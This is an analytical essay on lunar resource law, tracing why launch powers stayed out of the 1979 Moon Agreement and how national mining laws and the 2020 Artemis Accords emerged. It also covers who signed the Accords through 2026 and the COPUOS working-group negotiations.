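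France became the first launch power to sign, on 29 January 1980. Ratiner told the subcommittee he understood that French officials had taken the treaty "straight up" for approval, bypassing colleagues who knew about the seabed talks. This is weak evidence, because Ratiner opposed the treaty and was repeating what he had heard. If true, it might also explain why France never ratified, since those colleagues would have had time to object after the signing.

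India had argued for common heritage for a decade and signed the agreement on 18 January 1982, but it has not ratified it either. By 1982 it had its own satellite launcher and may have begun to see the question as a launch power does. It may equally have seen little use in a mining treaty that the two states most able to mine had not joined.

Japan and Britain never signed. Ratiner predicted that Japan and the countries of Western Europe would wait to see what the United States did, and the outcome for these two fits his prediction. Austria and the Netherlands, which had no launchers of their own, did not wait. Austria signed in May 1980 and the Netherlands in January 1981, and both ratified.

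### What the treaty has done since 1984

Austria's ratification brought the Moon Agreement into force in July 1984, but only for the five states that had joined. The agreement was unlikely to bind other states through custom. As Owen had told the senators, a rule in a space treaty would not readily become customary law if a state with a major role in space rejected it.

Few states joined in the following years, and the treaty had nine parties by its twentieth anniversary (Andern 1999, *Twentieth Anniversary of the 1979 Moon Treaty*). The ten-year review provided for in Article 18 fell due in 1994 and left the text unchanged. The parties have never set up the mining regime, and none has reached the Moon on its own rockets.

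Work on lunar mining rules has since moved outside the Moon Agreement. In 2022 COPUOS set up a working group on space resources, with a five-year mandate, and in February 2025 it added a team to consider how states should consult each other about lunar activities. Both are open to all COPUOS members, whether or not they have joined the Moon Agreement. *ATLAC and the early emergence of lunar governance*, published in The Space Review, describes how the Space Treaty Project first tried to rescue the Moon Agreement by drafting an agreement to implement it. The group now proposes a separate agreement under the Outer Space Treaty, which the launch powers have already joined.

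### Testing the explanations

Andern reports that space lawyers most often blame Article 11, especially its common heritage principle. But the United States had proposed the phrase during the negotiations in 1972, and five of the six launch powers sponsored the resolution commending the treaty in 1979, so they can hardly have found the principle itself unacceptable. American opposition began when people outside the delegation read the text with the seabed talks in mind. Dubs recalled that American negotiators had given industry the same assurance about the seabed in 1970, that common heritage would mean only what a later treaty defined it to mean.

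The phrase itself matters only to treaties about areas that no state owns, but negotiators on any subject may borrow a term to reach agreement and later find that it has taken on a meaning elsewhere that their own legislature will not accept.

The vagueness of Article 11.5, the promise to establish a regime, troubled even moderate witnesses. Charles Sheffield, president of the American Astronautical Society, wanted its terms clarified before the United States ratified, so that a company could estimate how much of its profit it might lose. Frosch was less worried, since investors never know what taxes Congress will impose in ten years. Vagueness alone cannot explain why the launch powers stayed out, because they all joined the Outer Space Treaty, which is also vague. Gaps in that treaty generally leave a state free to act, whereas Article 11.5 commits it to negotiate limits without knowing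 what they will be.

This problem could recur in any agreement that leaves its hardest terms for later, but it is difficult to avoid. Ratiner admitted that states could not have agreed on a precise definition, so a clearer Article 11 would probably have meant no treaty in 1979.

A related explanation is that states feared a supranational authority. The Space Review says that many countries expected one like the seabed authority, whose permission they would need to mine, and that most countries rejected the treaty as a result. There is good evidence that the two superpowers had this fear. Ratiner predicted an organisation with a one-nation-one-vote assembly in which the United States would lose the important decisions, and the Soviet Union had objected to supranational control in 1976. There is much less reason to think that most countries shared the fear, since they had no space programme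 to restrict and might have gained votes and money from such an authority.

Owen thought a set of rules would satisfy Article 11.5 without a new authority. But the treaty did not rule out an authority, and that possibility was enough for its opponents to object. This objection to the Moon Agreement is more likely than the others to reappear in other fields, because powerful states would have similar reasons to resist any international body that could license or forbid their activities.

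The L5 Society's newsletter ran a report on the hearings, supplied by Ratiner's office, which said that "L-5ers get all the credit" for the administration's decision to put off signing. The claim is self-serving but partly true. Owen confirmed that the agencies were studying the treaty because of the controversy, and the society had led the opposition. The delay left the decision to Reagan. Carter might otherwise have signed in 1980, although reservations in the Foreign Relations Committee suggest that ratification would still have been difficult.

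A lobby of 4,000 people could have this effect partly because the treaty had few organised defenders. Neither of the two professional space societies at the hearings had taken a position on it. Any treaty that needs the US Senate's approval is vulnerable in the same way, since 34 of the 100 senators can block it. But American lobbying can at most indirectly explain why the Soviet Union, China and Japan stayed out, if those governments were waiting for the United States to act.

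The remaining explanation is that nobody was about to mine the Moon, so joining brought no immediate benefit. TIME's *Lunar Dustup* said that neither superpower was likely to explore the Moon further any time soon. NASA told the subcommittee that a first test of the technology might be possible between 2000 and 2010, and that mining would need at least as much investment as the Apollo programme. Louis Friedman and Jerry Grey, speaking for the aeronautics institute, said that industry had no real plans to exploit the Moon and would make none until the economic risk fell, regardless of the law.

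This explanation covers more states than the others, including the many that supported common heritage but never ratified. It also helps explain why the United States stayed out. Ratiner accepted that the United States had been willing to accept seabed rules it disliked in return for freedom of navigation, but the Moon Agreement contained nothing of comparable value in return for accepting Article 11.

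But the remoteness of mining cannot be the only reason the launch powers stayed out. If it were, interest in joining should have grown as mining came closer. Space agencies and companies have been returning to the Moon since the 2010s, partly to look for ice, yet no launch power has joined. The objections to Article 11 seem to have become more important over time to states that expect to mine.

The long wait for any benefit is also the main difference between the Moon Agreement and a limit on AI computing. In 1980 a government could ignore the treaty because lunar mining was decades away. AI computing is already valuable, so a government asked to limit it would have to weigh an immediate loss. The affected companies would also have far more money to oppose a limit than the L5 Society had to oppose the treaty.

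## 2015 to 2020: national mining laws and the text of the Artemis Accords

The Outer Space Treaty did not settle who owns ice or metal that a company digs up on the Moon, and the launch powers did not join the Moon Agreement, which was meant to lead to an answer. From 2015, a few governments answered the question in their own laws. In 2020, the United States began trying to persuade other states to accept the same answer.

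### Four national laws

The United States enacted the first national space mining law on 25 November 2015. Title IV of the *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act* entitles American citizens and companies to own, use and sell the space resources they recover commercially. It defines a space resource as a non-living resource found in place in outer space, including water and minerals. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over, or ownership of, any celestial body.

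An essay in The Space Review argues that the law leaves unclear what a citizen can own, because land is also a non-living resource. But the law grants rights only to resources that a company has "obtained", so a claim to the ground would be hard to sustain. The Moon Agreement makes much the same distinction between resources in place and those already extracted. The two texts differ more on miners' obligations to everyone else. The American law does not require miners to share benefits or to wait for an international regime.

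When Congress created this right, it had no system for supervising miners. It gave the president 180 days to report on the powers that federal agencies would need to meet the country's international obligations, which include the duty of supervision in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

Luxembourg was next to pass a law, and the official English version, Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017), begins, "Space resources are capable of being owned." Chambers' *Luxembourg law on the exploration and use of space resources* translates the last word as "appropriated", which is awkwardly close to the national appropriation that Article II forbids. Chambers also reports that the legislators reasoned partly by analogy with the high seas, whose resources people may use without appropriating the sea. The government had to amend an earlier draft after a negative opinion from the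 Council of State, according to The Space Review's *Luxembourg’s law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship*.

A company needs written authorisation from Luxembourg's ministers, who check its finances and the reputation of its main shareholders. It must have its registered office and central administration in the country, but its shareholders can be of any nationality, so foreign investors can obtain the right by founding a company there. A few months before Luxembourg passed its law, some delegations in the COPUOS legal subcommittee had objected to this kind of arrangement, calling it unacceptable for companies to exploit space resources under a "flag of convenience". *The Artemis Accords* (Deplano, 2021), an article by a law lecturer at the University of Leicester, quotes their complaint.

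Article 18 of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government's *Federal Law No. (12) of 2019* (2019) left the conditions for acquiring and selling space resources to the Cabinet, without declaring that anyone could own them. The current rules, in the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (204) of 2025 Regarding the Space Resources Regulations* (2025), give authorised operators an express right to own, sell and dispose of what they extract.

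Japan passed its law in June 2021, eight months after signing the Accords, and became the fourth country with a space resources law, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *Japan fourth country in the world to pass space resources law* (2021). Under Article 5 of the act (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities*, 2021), a company owns what it mines under a licensed plan once it takes possession with the intention to own. The government must normally publish the place, method and duration of each licensed project. Under Article 6, the act must not unjustly harm other states' freedom to explore and use space.

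All four countries were among the first eight signatories of the Accords. Their laws protect a company against its own government and in its own country's courts, but no other state has to recognise the company's title. They also cannot keep a foreign rival away from a deposit, which was Senator Schmitt's worry in 1980. For example, the UAE's space agency can decide which operator has priority at a site, but only "at the national level". A mining company therefore needs other governments to accept its claim.

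### The executive order of April 2020

President Trump signed Executive Order 13914 on 6 April 2020. The order (Federal Register, 2020) states that uncertainty about the right to use space resources had discouraged some companies from joining American plans to return to the Moon. It also cites questions about the status of the Moon Agreement, which had 18 parties at the time and 17 in 2026. It describes the agreement as neither "effective" nor "necessary" as a guide to commercial activity.

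Under the order, the United States does not view outer space as a "global commons", a loose term for areas outside any state's territory that all states share. The Outer Space Treaty does not use the phrase, so rejecting it does not breach the treaty. The order also claimed no territory and limited the policy to what "applicable law" allows. But common heritage had been one way to turn the idea of a commons into binding rules, and the order rejected that approach.

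The order also directed the Secretary of State to object whenever another state or an international organisation treated the Moon Agreement as customary law. A state that objects consistently while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it. The instruction was a precaution, since no launch power had joined the agreement.

The order also directed the Secretary of State to seek joint statements and "bilateral and multilateral arrangements" with other states on the use of space resources, and to report to the president within 180 days, by 3 October. The 2026 text of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* still prints the order as a note to the ownership rules.

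### How the United States drafted the Accords

The public first heard of the Accords from a leak. In early May 2020, the Reuters story *Trump administration drafting 'Artemis Accords' pact for moon mining* (Roulette, 2020) reported that the administration was preparing a legal blueprint for lunar mining and had not yet formally shared it with allies. The administration planned to avoid a UN treaty process and approach "like-minded countries", according to Newsy's *U.S. aims to mine the moon*. Russia would not be an early partner, according to The Moscow Times' *‘Hostile’ Russia Excluded From U.S. Moon Mining Pact* (2020). When the first states signed, Foust of SpaceNews pointed out that American law also prohibited NASA from working bilaterally with China.

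NASA published a summary of the principles on 15 May. Over the next five months, NASA and the State Department refined the wording separately with each of a group of likely partners, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Eight Countries Sign Artemis Accords*. Wall's *8 nations sign US-led Artemis Accords for moon exploration and beyond* reports that Mike Gold, who ran NASA's international relations, said Japan had persuaded the agency to cover comets and asteroids as well as the Moon and Mars.

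On 13 October 2020 Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Accords. The Moon Agreement had taken nine years to negotiate. The Accords went faster partly because the United States chose whom to consult, so the states most likely to object had no chance to block the text. The Accords were also non-binding, so they did not need the US Senate's consent.

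The speed of the drafting left readers with less evidence of what the text means. *The Artemis Accords and the Future of International Space Law*, published by the American Society of International Law, notes that COPUOS never debated the text and that no record of the drafting is available. The Moon Agreement's negotiating record helps readers judge whether it imposed a moratorium, but the Accords have no comparable record to show what the partners meant by an ambiguous phrase. Japan's addition is known only because Gold mentioned it to reporters.

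### One common text and many separate agreements

The eight states signed the Accords as a single document. Any other state can add its signature by submitting it to the American government, which keeps the original. Early descriptions had called the Accords bilateral. In *The Artemis Accords and the Next Generation of Outer Space Governance*, written in mid-2020 before the final text appeared, Fidler expected a set of agreements between NASA and individual foreign space agencies.

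The word "bilateral" does fit the agreements that put the principles into practice. When two signatories plan a joint project, section 2 of NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) calls for a separate instrument, such as a memorandum of understanding or an arrangement under an existing treaty. In it, the partners settle liability, intellectual property and the transfer of goods and technical data. The instrument should also refer to the Accords and include provisions for carrying out their principles. A principle that is only a political promise in the Accords can become a legal duty if the partners write it into a binding agreement.

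A state that signs the Accords can negotiate for a project or a seat on a spacecraft, but is not entitled to either. Deplano writes that states wishing to work with NASA must in practice accept the principles first, and Gold said much the same to reporters, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Eight Countries Sign NASA's Artemis Accords*. The condition was not strictly applied, however. When Deplano wrote in 2021, Germany was helping to build Orion, the capsule for the lunar missions, without having taken an official position on the Accords.

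### Where the Accords apply

Section 1 limits the Accords to the civil activities of the signatories' civil space agencies. It covers activities on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, in orbit around the Moon or Mars, at the Lagrangian points of the Earth-Moon system, and in transit between these places.

The list omits Earth orbit, so a data centre in low Earth orbit falls outside the Accords. The Accords also cover transit between the listed places. A spacecraft that briefly circles the Earth on its way to the Moon might be in transit, but a satellite that stays in Earth orbit is not travelling between any of those places. Section 11 supports this reading because it adapts a set of UN guidelines to "operations beyond low-Earth orbit". Section 12 deals with orbital debris, much of which circles the Earth, but it applies only to missions that section 1 covers.

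The Accords are limited by operator as well as by location. In Section 2, each signatory commits to ensuring that "entities acting on its behalf" comply, which covers NASA's contractors but not companies acting for themselves. The Accords would therefore apply to a data centre that NASA ran in orbit around the Moon, but not to one that a company ran there for its own customers.

### What the signatories promise

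The signatories promise in section 4 to share information about their space policies and exploration plans "in accordance with their national rules and regulations". They also plan to publish scientific results, but section 8 exempts private operations unless a company is working for a signatory. The Accords contain no right of inspection like the one in Article 15 of the Moon Agreement, though the Outer Space Treaty's more limited right to visit lunar installations still applies.

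Section 7 requires partners in a joint project to decide which of them will register each space object. The choice affects who controls the object, because the registering state keeps jurisdiction over it under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty.

In section 10, the signatories affirm that mining in space does not "inherently" amount to the national appropriation that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids. The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that some extraction does, for example if a state used a mine to take permanent control of an area. Extraction should comply with the treaty, and the signatories commit to informing the UN Secretary-General and the public about it. They also intend to use their experience to help develop international rules, including in COPUOS.

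Section 11, the longest, introduces safety zones, the areas in which an operation, or an accident during it, could reasonably cause harmful interference with someone else's activities. A landing, for instance, blows rock and dust across the Moon's surface. Deplano notes that in 2011 NASA recommended a two-kilometre radius around historic American equipment to protect it from such damage.

A signatory that sets up a zone should notify the other signatories and the Secretary-General, and must explain the basis for the zone if another signatory asks. The zone's size should reflect the operation and accepted engineering principles, and the zone should end when the operation does. Other signatories commit to giving notice and coordinating before they operate inside a reasonable zone, but they do not promise to stay out. Section 11 also repeats the principle of free access to all areas of celestial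 bodies.

Before the full text appeared, The Space Review's *The Artemis Accords* warned that safety zones would work as exclusive economic zones, especially if "harmful interference" included economic harm. The final text partly addresses this concern by tying the zones to the risks of an operation and making them temporary. Cassandra Steer, a space law scholar who had been "quite skeptical", told The Space Review that the published wording had eased some of her concerns. But a mine may operate for decades, and if it lies on the only good ice in a crater, a newcomer's right of access may be worth little in practice.

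Russia's 1993 space law contains a similar idea. Deplano cites a provision that allows binding safety rules for both Russians and foreigners in the immediate vicinity of a Russian space object. The Accords are less demanding of outsiders, because states that have not signed have made no commitment about the zones.

Several clauses keep the Accords non-binding. Section 1 describes them as a "political commitment", and section 13 states that they are not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires UN members to register their treaties. The British government's page *The Artemis Accords* (2020) nevertheless lists them as an "International treaty". Section 13 also commits the signatories to periodic consultations, but the Accords have no court, no permanent staff and no penalty for a breach. Where the Accords restate a duty from the Outer Space Treaty, that duty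 still binds the treaty's parties.

| | Moon Agreement | Artemis Accords |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | COPUOS, by consensus, 1970 to 1979 | NASA and the US State Department, with comments from chosen partners, 2020 |
| Legal force | Binding on its 17 parties | Political commitment |
| Resource rule | No ownership of resources in place; parties promise an international regime once mining is about to become feasible | Extraction is not inherently national appropriation; signatories inform the UN of it |
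| Benefit sharing | Equitable sharing, on terms for the future regime to settle | None |
| Entry condition | Ratification or accession; five ratifications brought it into force | Signature, open to any state |
| Inducement to join | A vote on the mining rules and a possible share of the benefits | A chance to take part in the Artemis programme through separate agreements |
| Territorial scope | The Moon and other bodies in the solar system except the Earth, with orbits and other paths to or around them | The Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, orbits of the Moon and Mars, Earth-Moon Lagrangian points, and transit between these places |

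The inducements to join differ most in timing. A state that joined the Moon Agreement could hope for benefits from an industry that did not yet exist, while a signatory of the Accords could start discussing a project with NASA immediately. The United States could offer this because it was already paying for a lunar programme that other states wanted to join.

### Is extraction a form of appropriation?

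The main legal dispute is whether section 10 is compatible with the ban on national appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. The signatories hold that taking material from a place differs from taking the place itself. Deplano cites legal scholars who agree, including one who found no general ban on private exploitation in treaties or customary law.

Other lawyers disagree or have doubts. Stephan Hobe accused the Americans of trying "to walk softly to legitimise their deviation" from the treaty. Steven Freeland and Ram Jakhu had questioned in 2009 whether resource extraction could be lawful without a dedicated international framework. One can argue that a government that may not appropriate the Moon has no power to give a company ownership of pieces of it.

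Lunar ice is part of the ground, and in that respect it is more like the minerals of the deep seabed than the fish in Luxembourg's comparison with the high seas. The General Assembly had declared those minerals common heritage, but the United States later disputed what that phrase required of miners. The seabed is therefore the better analogy, but it raises the same dispute as the Moon Agreement, and neither comparison settles the matter.

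Deplano asks whether the Accords could have settled what Article II means. Under the rules of interpretation codified in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the way parties apply a treaty can establish its meaning if it shows that they all agree. Eight signatories were too few to show agreement among the 110 states that were then parties to the Outer Space Treaty. Deplano also finds section 10 too vague and partly circular, because it requires extraction to comply with the treaty without explaining how.

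Deplano concludes that section 10 endorses one possible reading of Article II and does not bind the treaty's other parties to that reading. Their silence could eventually count as acceptance, but Russia and China had already reacted negatively. The 78 signatures of 2026 are stronger evidence of support than the original eight, but they are still not agreement among all the parties. Frans von der Dunk, another space lawyer, thinks the purpose of the Accords is to gather support for the American interpretation, in which case each new signature helps the American case without settling it.

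Deplano argues more broadly that the Accords changed how states make space law. The UN treaties were anticipatory, meaning that states wrote rules for activities that had not yet begun. The Accords follow what Deplano calls adaptive governance, in which states start from a few principles, gain experience and adjust the rules in stages. Signatories would mine under section 10 or set up safety zones under section 11, report what they had done, and take the lessons to COPUOS, whose discussions would then influence what they did next.

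The approach resembles the "building blocks" that a Hague-based working group from governments, industry and universities completed in 2019. The group also proposed safety zones, but added options for settling disputes and a voluntary international fund for sharing benefits. The Accords have neither, which Deplano calls "a significant flaw" that later revisions could correct. Deplano also concedes that the approach favours states already active in space and could widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

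The Space Review's critic objects that this approach starts with practice, so the state with the best technology sets the terms before others have a say. The critic's essay recommends a binding agreement to implement the Moon Agreement that would give companies property rights in return for public obligations. Fidler answers that the United States was building on the Outer Space Treaty and could use its influence to give practical meaning to the treaty's general principles.

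The critic identifies a real weakness, since Sections 10 and 11 express only an intention to contribute to international rules. A signatory would not have to change its conduct if most of COPUOS disagreed with it. The committee works by consensus, so the United States could also block any text it opposed. But the critic's alternative depends on the launch powers accepting a treaty they had avoided for forty years. The critic argues that they stayed out because the treaty was incomplete, and expects an implementing agreement that secures private property rights to meet their concerns. That might reassure mining companies, but the United States had just declared the Moon Agreement unnecessary.

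## 2020 to 2026: who signed the Accords, who refused, and what has come of them

Ukraine became the ninth signatory of the Artemis Accords in November 2020, a month after the first eight. Five more states signed in 2021, nine in 2022, ten in 2023, 19 in 2024 and seven in 2025. Another 19 signed between January and October 2026, ending with Vietnam on 28 October, which brought the total to 78. Thirty-five of the 78 signatories are in Europe, 19 in Asia, nine in Africa, eight in South America, five in North America and two in Oceania.

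Unlike the Moon Agreement, the Accords have attracted launch powers. The signatories include the United States, France, Japan, Britain, India, Israel and South Korea, all of which have put satellites into orbit on their own rockets. The launch powers that have not signed are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Signing the Accords requires little of a government. Many states signed through the head of their space agency, and Austria, Panama, Jordan and Djibouti signed through their ambassadors in Washington. The 78 signatures are therefore weaker evidence of commitment than ratifications would be.

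### Reasons for signing

In April 2026 the Artemis II astronauts became the first people in more than fifty years to travel around the Moon. Latvia signed the Accords on 20 April, and Jordan, Morocco, Malta, Ireland and Paraguay followed by 7 May. Eleven more states signed by the end of October, four of them in a single week of September, NASA reported in *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories* (Dooren, 2026).

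The flight probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. On 24 March, before the launch, NASA held an event called Ignition, after which it offered signatories more ways to contribute to its planned Moon Base. The signatories' annual workshop was due in May, which gave governments a convenient date to sign by. And 19 states had signed in 2024, when no Artemis mission flew. The prospect of a flight may have mattered as much as the flight. When Portugal signed in January 2026, the head of its space agency was already referring to the imminent return to the Moon, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal*.

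The offer to signatories has become more specific since 2020. When Türkiye signed on 31 August 2026, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency had invited every signatory to contribute to the Moon Base, for example with major hardware, scientific instruments or CubeSats, which are small satellites built to a standard size (NASA, 2026).

Türkiye can clearly use such contacts, because it plans to send its own spacecraft to the Moon in early 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye joins Artemis Accords, plans Moon mission for 2027*). Paraguay, by contrast, had launched only one satellite and was preparing a second when it signed. The minister who runs its space agency said that signing would strengthen the country's position in the global space community and open opportunities for research (NASA). Peru's vice foreign minister said his country had joined in 2024 to take part in a "cutting-edge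 dialogue mechanism" and to form ties that would help its scientific and aerospace development. The chairman of Saudi Arabia's space commission expected the Accords to "supercharge" science and innovation, according to GDN Online.

Officials make statements like these at ceremonies, where nobody dwells on doubts. Still, they talk about partnership and development, not about who owns lunar ice, and that affects how much legal weight the signatures can carry. The United States would like the signatures to count as support for its view that mining is not appropriation, but a government that signed to get an instrument onto a lander may have given little thought to Article II of the Outer Space Treaty.

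### The Moon Agreement's parties

Twelve of the 17 parties to the Moon Agreement have signed the Accords. The dates when countries joined the treaty come from the UN's official status list.

| Party to the Moon Agreement | Ratified or acceded | Signed the Accords |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | May 1981 | October 2025 |
| Uruguay | November 1981 | February 2024 |
| Chile | November 1981 | October 2024 |
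| Netherlands | February 1983 | November 2023 |
| Austria | June 1984 | December 2024 |
| Pakistan | February 1986 | No |
| Australia | July 1986 | October 2020 |
| Mexico | October 1991 | December 2021 |
| Morocco | January 1993 | April 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | January 2001 | No |
| Belgium | June 2004 | January 2024 |
| Peru | November 2005 | May 2024 |
| Lebanon | April 2006 | No |
| Türkiye | February 2012 | August 2026 |
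| Kuwait | April 2014 | No |
| Venezuela | November 2016 | No |
| Armenia | January 2018 | June 2024 |

The Philippines, Uruguay, Chile, the Netherlands and Austria, whose ratifications brought the Moon Agreement into force in 1984, have all signed the Accords. France, India and Romania, which signed the Moon Agreement in the early 1980s but never ratified it, have also signed the Accords. Guatemala, the only other state that signed the Agreement without ratifying it, has not joined them.

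Five parties to the Moon Agreement have not signed the Accords. Pakistan and Venezuela have joined the lunar station project that China and Russia lead, and Kazakhstan leases the Baikonur launch site to Russia. Those ties may explain why these three stayed out, but not the absence of Kuwait and Lebanon. Loyalty to the Moon Agreement is a less likely reason, since its twelve other parties signed the Accords.

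### Saudi Arabia's withdrawal

Saudi Arabia acceded to the Moon Agreement in July 2012 and signed the Accords on 14 July 2022. On 5 January 2023, it notified the UN Secretary-General that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. Under Article 20, its withdrawal took effect a year later, on 5 January 2024, and reduced the number of parties from 18 to 17. No state had withdrawn from any of the five UN space treaties before, according to *The Moon Agreement*, a McGill University commentary by Stefan-Michael Wedenig and Jack Wright Nelson.

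The Saudi government was not required to give reasons for withdrawing, and gave none. Wedenig and Nelson suggest three possibilities: it had come to see the treaty as an obstacle to its space programme, the United States had asked it to leave, or it thought the treaty had failed and wanted to tidy up its commitments. Finnigan (2023), who approved of the withdrawal, pointed to Article 11, on resources. Listner's *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement* called the decision "not entirely unexpected", given the country's interest in its space industry and its signature of the Accords.

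The timing makes some connection with the Accords likely. But the Accords did not require Saudi Arabia to leave, since Australia and Mexico had already signed them and stayed in the treaty. Wedenig and Nelson expected Australia, Mexico, France and India to decide the Moon Agreement's fate within the year. They thought it would be fatal to the agreement if Australia or Mexico withdrew, or if France or India formally withdrew its signature. None of the four did. Ten more parties have signed the Accords since Saudi Arabia gave notice, and no other state had left the treaty by June 2026.

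### How a state can belong to both

Australia has told COPUOS that it considers the two texts compatible, and Mexico appears to agree, according to McGill University's commentary. However, the preamble to the Accords affirms the other four UN space treaties by name and omits the Moon Agreement, although Australia was a founding signatory and could have asked for a mention.

The two texts can be read as compatible on ownership, because the Moon Agreement bans it only for resources "in place", but they are harder to reconcile on timing. Wedenig and Nelson point out that section 10 of the Accords implies signatories intend to extract resources before states have agreed on further rules, while Article 11.5 of the Moon Agreement can be read as requiring an international regime first.

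The Moon Agreement's negotiating history suggests that it contains no moratorium on mining. If so, Australia could take part in an early mine without breaching the treaty. It would still have to negotiate a mining regime with the other parties, but the Accords do not prevent this, and Australia could present experience gained under the Accords as preparation for those negotiations.

If the Moon Agreement's parties proposed a regime that charged fees on a mine in which NASA was a partner, Australia would have to choose between its main partner in space and the other parties to the treaty. Legally, the Moon Agreement would take priority, because it binds Australia and the Accords do not. No party has yet had to make this choice, and governments do not always put a binding commitment first when another is worth more to them.

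France and India have a narrower legal problem because they signed the Moon Agreement but never ratified it. They must avoid acts that would defeat its purpose until they make clear that they do not intend to join. Wedenig and Nelson ask whether signing the Accords was such an act. That seems a stretch, since signing a political statement extracts nothing from the Moon. It is also fairly clear that neither government plans to join, because neither has ratified the agreement in more than forty years.

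### Why China and Russia stay out

In 2020 the head of Russia's space agency, Dmitry Rogozin, called the American plans for a station in lunar orbit too centred on the United States. Russia also condemned the Accords as an attempt to write space law in America's favour. Chinese media with links to the government compared them to the enclosure of land by European colonial powers. That comparison did not come from a ministry, but it fits the way China presents itself in COPUOS, as a defender of poorer states. According to Martinez, China was among the delegations at the committee's 2026 session that insisted on keeping the term "developing countries" in UN documents.

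The objection that the United States wrote the rules for its own benefit has some force, because it drafted the text without consulting China or Russia. The objection is less convincing as a defence of the UN process, because neither country has joined the Moon Agreement, which COPUOS wrote and which contains the benefit-sharing that critics find missing from the Accords.

American law gives China a further reason to stay out. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a condition Congress attaches to NASA's budget, has barred the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese companies unless Congress authorises it or NASA certifies that the activity poses no security risk. China could still sign the Accords, which are open to any state, but the law removes most of the reward for signing, which is the chance of a project with NASA.

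No such law applies to Russia, which still shares the International Space Station with the United States. NASA's crew for autumn 2026 included a Russian cosmonaut. Russia's refusal therefore has more to do with the terms of lunar cooperation and its wider relations with the United States than with a legal barrier.

Answering questions in October 2026, NASA's deputy administrator, Matt Anderson, said Russia and China might be able to join if they one day came to share the principles, but that he saw no sign of this at present, according to Anadolu Agency's *77. Uluslararası Uzay Kongresi'nde "Artemis Anlaşmaları" bilgilendirme toplantısı yapıldı* (2026). He also said NASA liked that the 76 signatories at the time were like-minded. A group that chooses members who already agree will have few disputes, but lunar missions may most need rules for dealing with states that disagree.

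### The rival lunar station

China and Russia agreed in March 2021 to build the International Lunar Research Station, a base they hope to have working near the Moon's south pole by about 2035. Other states join through agreements with the Chinese space agency. As with the Artemis programme, the leading members run the project and decide whom to invite, and neither the station nor the Accords is a UN undertaking.

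Thailand, Senegal and Serbia belong to both groups. Each joined the Chinese-Russian station project before signing the Accords, which Thailand did in December 2024, Senegal in July 2025 and Serbia in July 2026. American officials have said that the station's partners are welcome to sign. When asked about signatories that work with China, Anderson replied that sovereign countries decide for themselves and that signing does not stop them from pursuing their national interests.

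A country can join both because the station is a construction project and the Accords are a set of principles, and neither bars its members from joining the other. But the overlap does little to extend the Accords to China. If Thailand's space agency put an instrument on the station, Thailand's promises under the Accords would cover the agency's own work there but not the Chinese and Russian equipment around it.

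It is sensible for small states to keep their options open by belonging to both groups, and their membership may be the closest thing to a channel between the two. But the three states that do belong to both have modest space programmes and are unlikely to influence where either group's leader lands.

### What the signatories have done together

Representatives of the signatories first met in September 2022 at the International Astronautical Congress, the space industry's main annual gathering. They have since added yearly workshops. The fourth took place in Lima on 13 and 14 May 2026, with participants from 30 countries (NASA (2026)). They reviewed the lunar missions their governments were planning and worked through a hypothetical scenario about operating on a crowded Moon. About 40 signatories attended a meeting at the congress in Antalya that October, where they discussed debris, including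 debris around the Moon. Roughly half the signatories attended each meeting, a respectable share given that many have no lunar plans.

The most practical result is a short list of what states should tell each other about a lunar mission. At a meeting in Sydney in September 2025, the signatories discussed how to avoid interference, covering expected launch dates, the general nature of activities and landing locations (NASA). These three facts would let a mission planner see that another lander was heading for the same crater. Judging whether a safety zone was reasonable would also require knowing its size, its duration and the engineering reasons for both.

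The signatories have not yet had to apply the more controversial parts of the Accords. Nobody is mining the Moon, so no government has had to defend a company's title to extracted ice under section 10. No safety zone has led to a dispute either, but there has been almost no traffic to test whether the zones work.

That may change soon. In May 2026 NASA expected more than a dozen landing missions over the following 18 months. Many of the planned missions, both American and Chinese, target the region around the south pole, where the ice is and good landing sites are few.

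If two signatories disagreed about a zone, section 11 would at least oblige one to explain it to the other. China has made no such commitment. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty would apply between China and the United States. It requires parties to show "due regard" for each other's interests and to consult before an activity that could cause harmful interference. The Wolf Amendment slows such contacts but does not rule them out. In 2021 NASA exchanged orbital data with the Chinese space agency so that their spacecraft around Mars would not collide.

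### The COPUOS working group on space resources

While the signatories were meeting, COPUOS was trying to write principles on mining that all its members could accept. Steven Freeland of Australia chairs the legal subcommittee's working group on space resources, and Ayman Mahmoud Mohamed Ahmed of Egypt is vice-chair. Freeland was an early skeptic of mining without an international framework. He is unusually well placed to chair the group because Australia belongs to both the Moon Agreement and the Accords.

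The group's first text, COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), appeared in March 2025, and delegations went through it in Vienna in May. The resulting text, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles* (2025), marks the changes made in those meetings and the proposals that the group had not yet discussed in detail. Delegations still disagreed about how to share benefits, what role private companies should have and how states should license and oversee them, according to Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025). They widely endorsed environmental protection in principle but did not agree on how to put it into practice.

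By October 2025 the draft included a possible sentence that extraction "does not inherently" amount to national appropriation, which is almost exactly the wording of section 10 of the Accords. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a submission by a non-governmental observer, shows that the sentence was among four proposed principles on which the group had no "common understanding". Square brackets marked a phrase that would make the sentence subject to other principles, and another that would extend it from extracting resources to using them.

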